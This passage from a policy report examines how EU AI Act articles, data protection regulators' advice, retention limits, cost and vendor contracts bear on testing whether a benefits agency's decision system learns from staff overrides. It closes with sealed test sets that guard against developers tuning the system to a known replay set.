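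### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include some that control access to essential services, so the Act probably applies to a benefits agency in the EU. Providers develop a system and put it on the market or into service, while deployers use it. An agency that builds its own system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 12, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific records only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The article has no such list for benefits systems, so the agency could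 arguably comply without logging who reviewed a claim or why they reversed the decision.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, disputes that reading for systems in which people and AI work together. It argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. Regulators haven't had to settle the question because the duty doesn't apply yet. An engineering guide from aai-institute also suggests logging expected outputs and users' changes, which would capture many overrides.

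Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can disregard, override or reverse their output, and stop them if necessary. This protects the person whose case is under review. A system could make the same mistake every month and still meet the requirement, as long as reviewers could reverse it each time.

Article 15 does address harmful influences on later decisions. It requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, the same term the EDPS uses for a desirable link between audits and updates. The agency had a harmful feedback loop when its system's own past refusals outnumbered the overrides in its training data. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular remedy, such as giving the overrides more weight.

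Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the system operates and, where relevant, to inform the provider. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It argues that real evidence would include a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention and where escalated cases go. All of this helps to show that someone could intervene, but not that an intervention changed the system's later decisions.

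Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months under Article 26(6), unless another law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs that the AI system generates automatically and that the deployer controls, so it may not cover overrides that reviewers record in separate casework software.

Article 72 comes closest to covering uptake. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, including data that deployers may supply. The Act's definition of this monitoring, which Springlex's *Article 72* reproduces, includes identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A provider that received thousands of overrides and never examined them would have trouble showing that it had looked for such a need. But the provider has to check whether its system still meets the Act's requirements, and a system can meet them without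 learning from its reviewers.

None of the five articles requires proof that overrides alter later decisions. The articles will also apply later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Most of the duties for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

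The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for systems like the agency's. The Commission could use the template to ask providers to report what they did with overrides and which version contained each change, without further amendment to the Act.

### Advice from data protection regulators

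In its 2025 paper, the EDPS also recommends regular external audits of the people who oversee automated decisions. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS suggests telling affected people how their feedback changed the system, which an agency can do honestly only if it has traced those changes. It also calls for standard measures of whether oversight detects and corrects errors. Attributable uptake could be one such measure, but the paper doesn't propose a formula. The paper also states that it doesn't interpret the law.

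In the 2023 version of its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK Information Commissioner's Office advised organisations to record whether people contested an automated decision and whether the decision changed as a result. It said that if challenges regularly changed decisions, the organisation should consider how to amend the system, for example by adding the corrected decisions to its training data. This closely matches the process being tested, in which human corrections change the system's later decisions. However, the guidance covers challenges by the people affected, not every override by staff, and it doesn't ask the organisation to test whether the amended system decides differently.

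### Privacy and retention limits

A claimant might reasonably object to an agency keeping their income records for years to test software, but six months, the AI Act's minimum for logs, would often be too short. Suppose the agency releases a new version on the first day of each quarter. An override from 10 January first affects the April version, and the agency can test the July version to see whether the change lasted. If it deletes the record on 10 July, it has nine days to run that test and can't use the claim to test the October version.

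The agency can keep a random sample of 400 overrides and a few hundred other claims instead of keeping everything. It can also replace names with codes and set a deletion date that allows for two or three updates. Auditors can run their tests on the agency's computers and take away only the totals. Removing names may affect a system that reads letters or other free text, so the agency should check that the edited files still produce the original recommendations.

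If some claimants have their records erased, the agency can still run both versions on the remaining claims. The comparison between versions stays fair, though the sample may no longer represent all overrides. The agency shouldn't compare the result with last year's published figure, which included the erased claims.

Reviewers have privacy interests too. The EDPS notes that people can exercise real control over a system only if they don't fear consequences for overriding it. Managers could use a log with reviewers' names to rank staff. Most tests need only a record of which decisions came from the same person, so the agency can give each reviewer a code and keep managers from seeing which code belongs to whom.

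### Cost

Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. If each claim takes up 200 kilobytes, all 40,000 claims a month come to 8 gigabytes, or 96 gigabytes a year. Staff would spend ten hours a month writing reasons for 600 overrides, at one minute each.

The panel that judges whether overrides were right takes much more work. If three people each spend 20 minutes per claim on 400 claims, they need 400 hours in total. The agency could convene the panel once a year and run the less demanding replay test at every release. Article 72 and both versions of the American guidance allow organisations to match their effort to the risk. A small agency with a simple rule might reasonably keep the records and skip the panel, but this would be much harder to justify for an agency whose mistakes leave people without rent money.

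### Vendor secrecy

SR 26-2 acknowledges that banks may not get the code or training data for decision software they buy from vendors. The earlier Federal Reserve and OCC guidance called for vendors to supply test results and monitor their products' performance, and for banks to examine vendor models through their outputs when they couldn't inspect the code.

Replay tests need only a model's outputs, so the agency's contract should require the vendor to keep old versions available for an agreed period. The contract should also require the vendor to repeat an update without the overrides when an auditor asks. The auditor would have to trust that the vendor ran the update honestly.

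The agency can avoid relying on that trust if it controls which overrides it sends. It can then run the staggered experiment itself by sending the vendor the overrides from a random half of its case classes first. The vendor doesn't need to disclose anything or know which classes' overrides are being held back. This doesn't work if the vendor's software collects every override automatically.

### Systems tuned to pass the test

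If developers know which 400 claims are in the replay set, they can write a rule that gives the reviewer's answer on each. The reversal rate would reach 100% even though every other seasonal worker would still get the same decision as before.

Developers can also tune a system without meaning to cheat. Suppose they build 20 versions without training on any overrides, and release the one that scores best on the replay set. In the earlier reruns without overrides, the reversal rate averaged 22% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the 20 versions vary in the same way, and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best should score about 1.87 standard deviations above the average:

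22 + 1.87 × 4.3 ≈ 30%

This matches the 30% average the agency got by training on the overrides. Choosing a version by its replay score also uses the overrides, so it counts as uptake if decisions on other claims change too. But some of the gain may be luck on those 400 claims, and that part won't benefit other claimants.

The remedy is to seal some of the test cases. Each month, someone outside the development team draws 50 overrides at random before the developers see the log, and stores them where the developers and the update script can't reach them. After eight months there are 400. The same person runs them only on versions ready for release, and reports the total without revealing which claims changed. Suppose a version scores 70% on the known set and 24% on the sealed set, while a version updated without the overrides scores 22% on the sealed set. Then the developers have mostly taught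 the system the known answers.

Sealing prevents the developers from learning from about 8% of the overrides. If they submit many versions, they also gradually learn about the sealed set from its totals, so the custodian should limit the number of attempts and replace the set regularly. Retired cases can go to the developers, who may find corrections in them that they had missed.

Sealed cases are harder to protect if the agency rents a language model, since each test sends the claims to the vendor. The contract can forbid the vendor from storing or training on them. If the agency can't verify that the vendor complies, it should treat each case as known once it has sent it, and use new cases for the next release.
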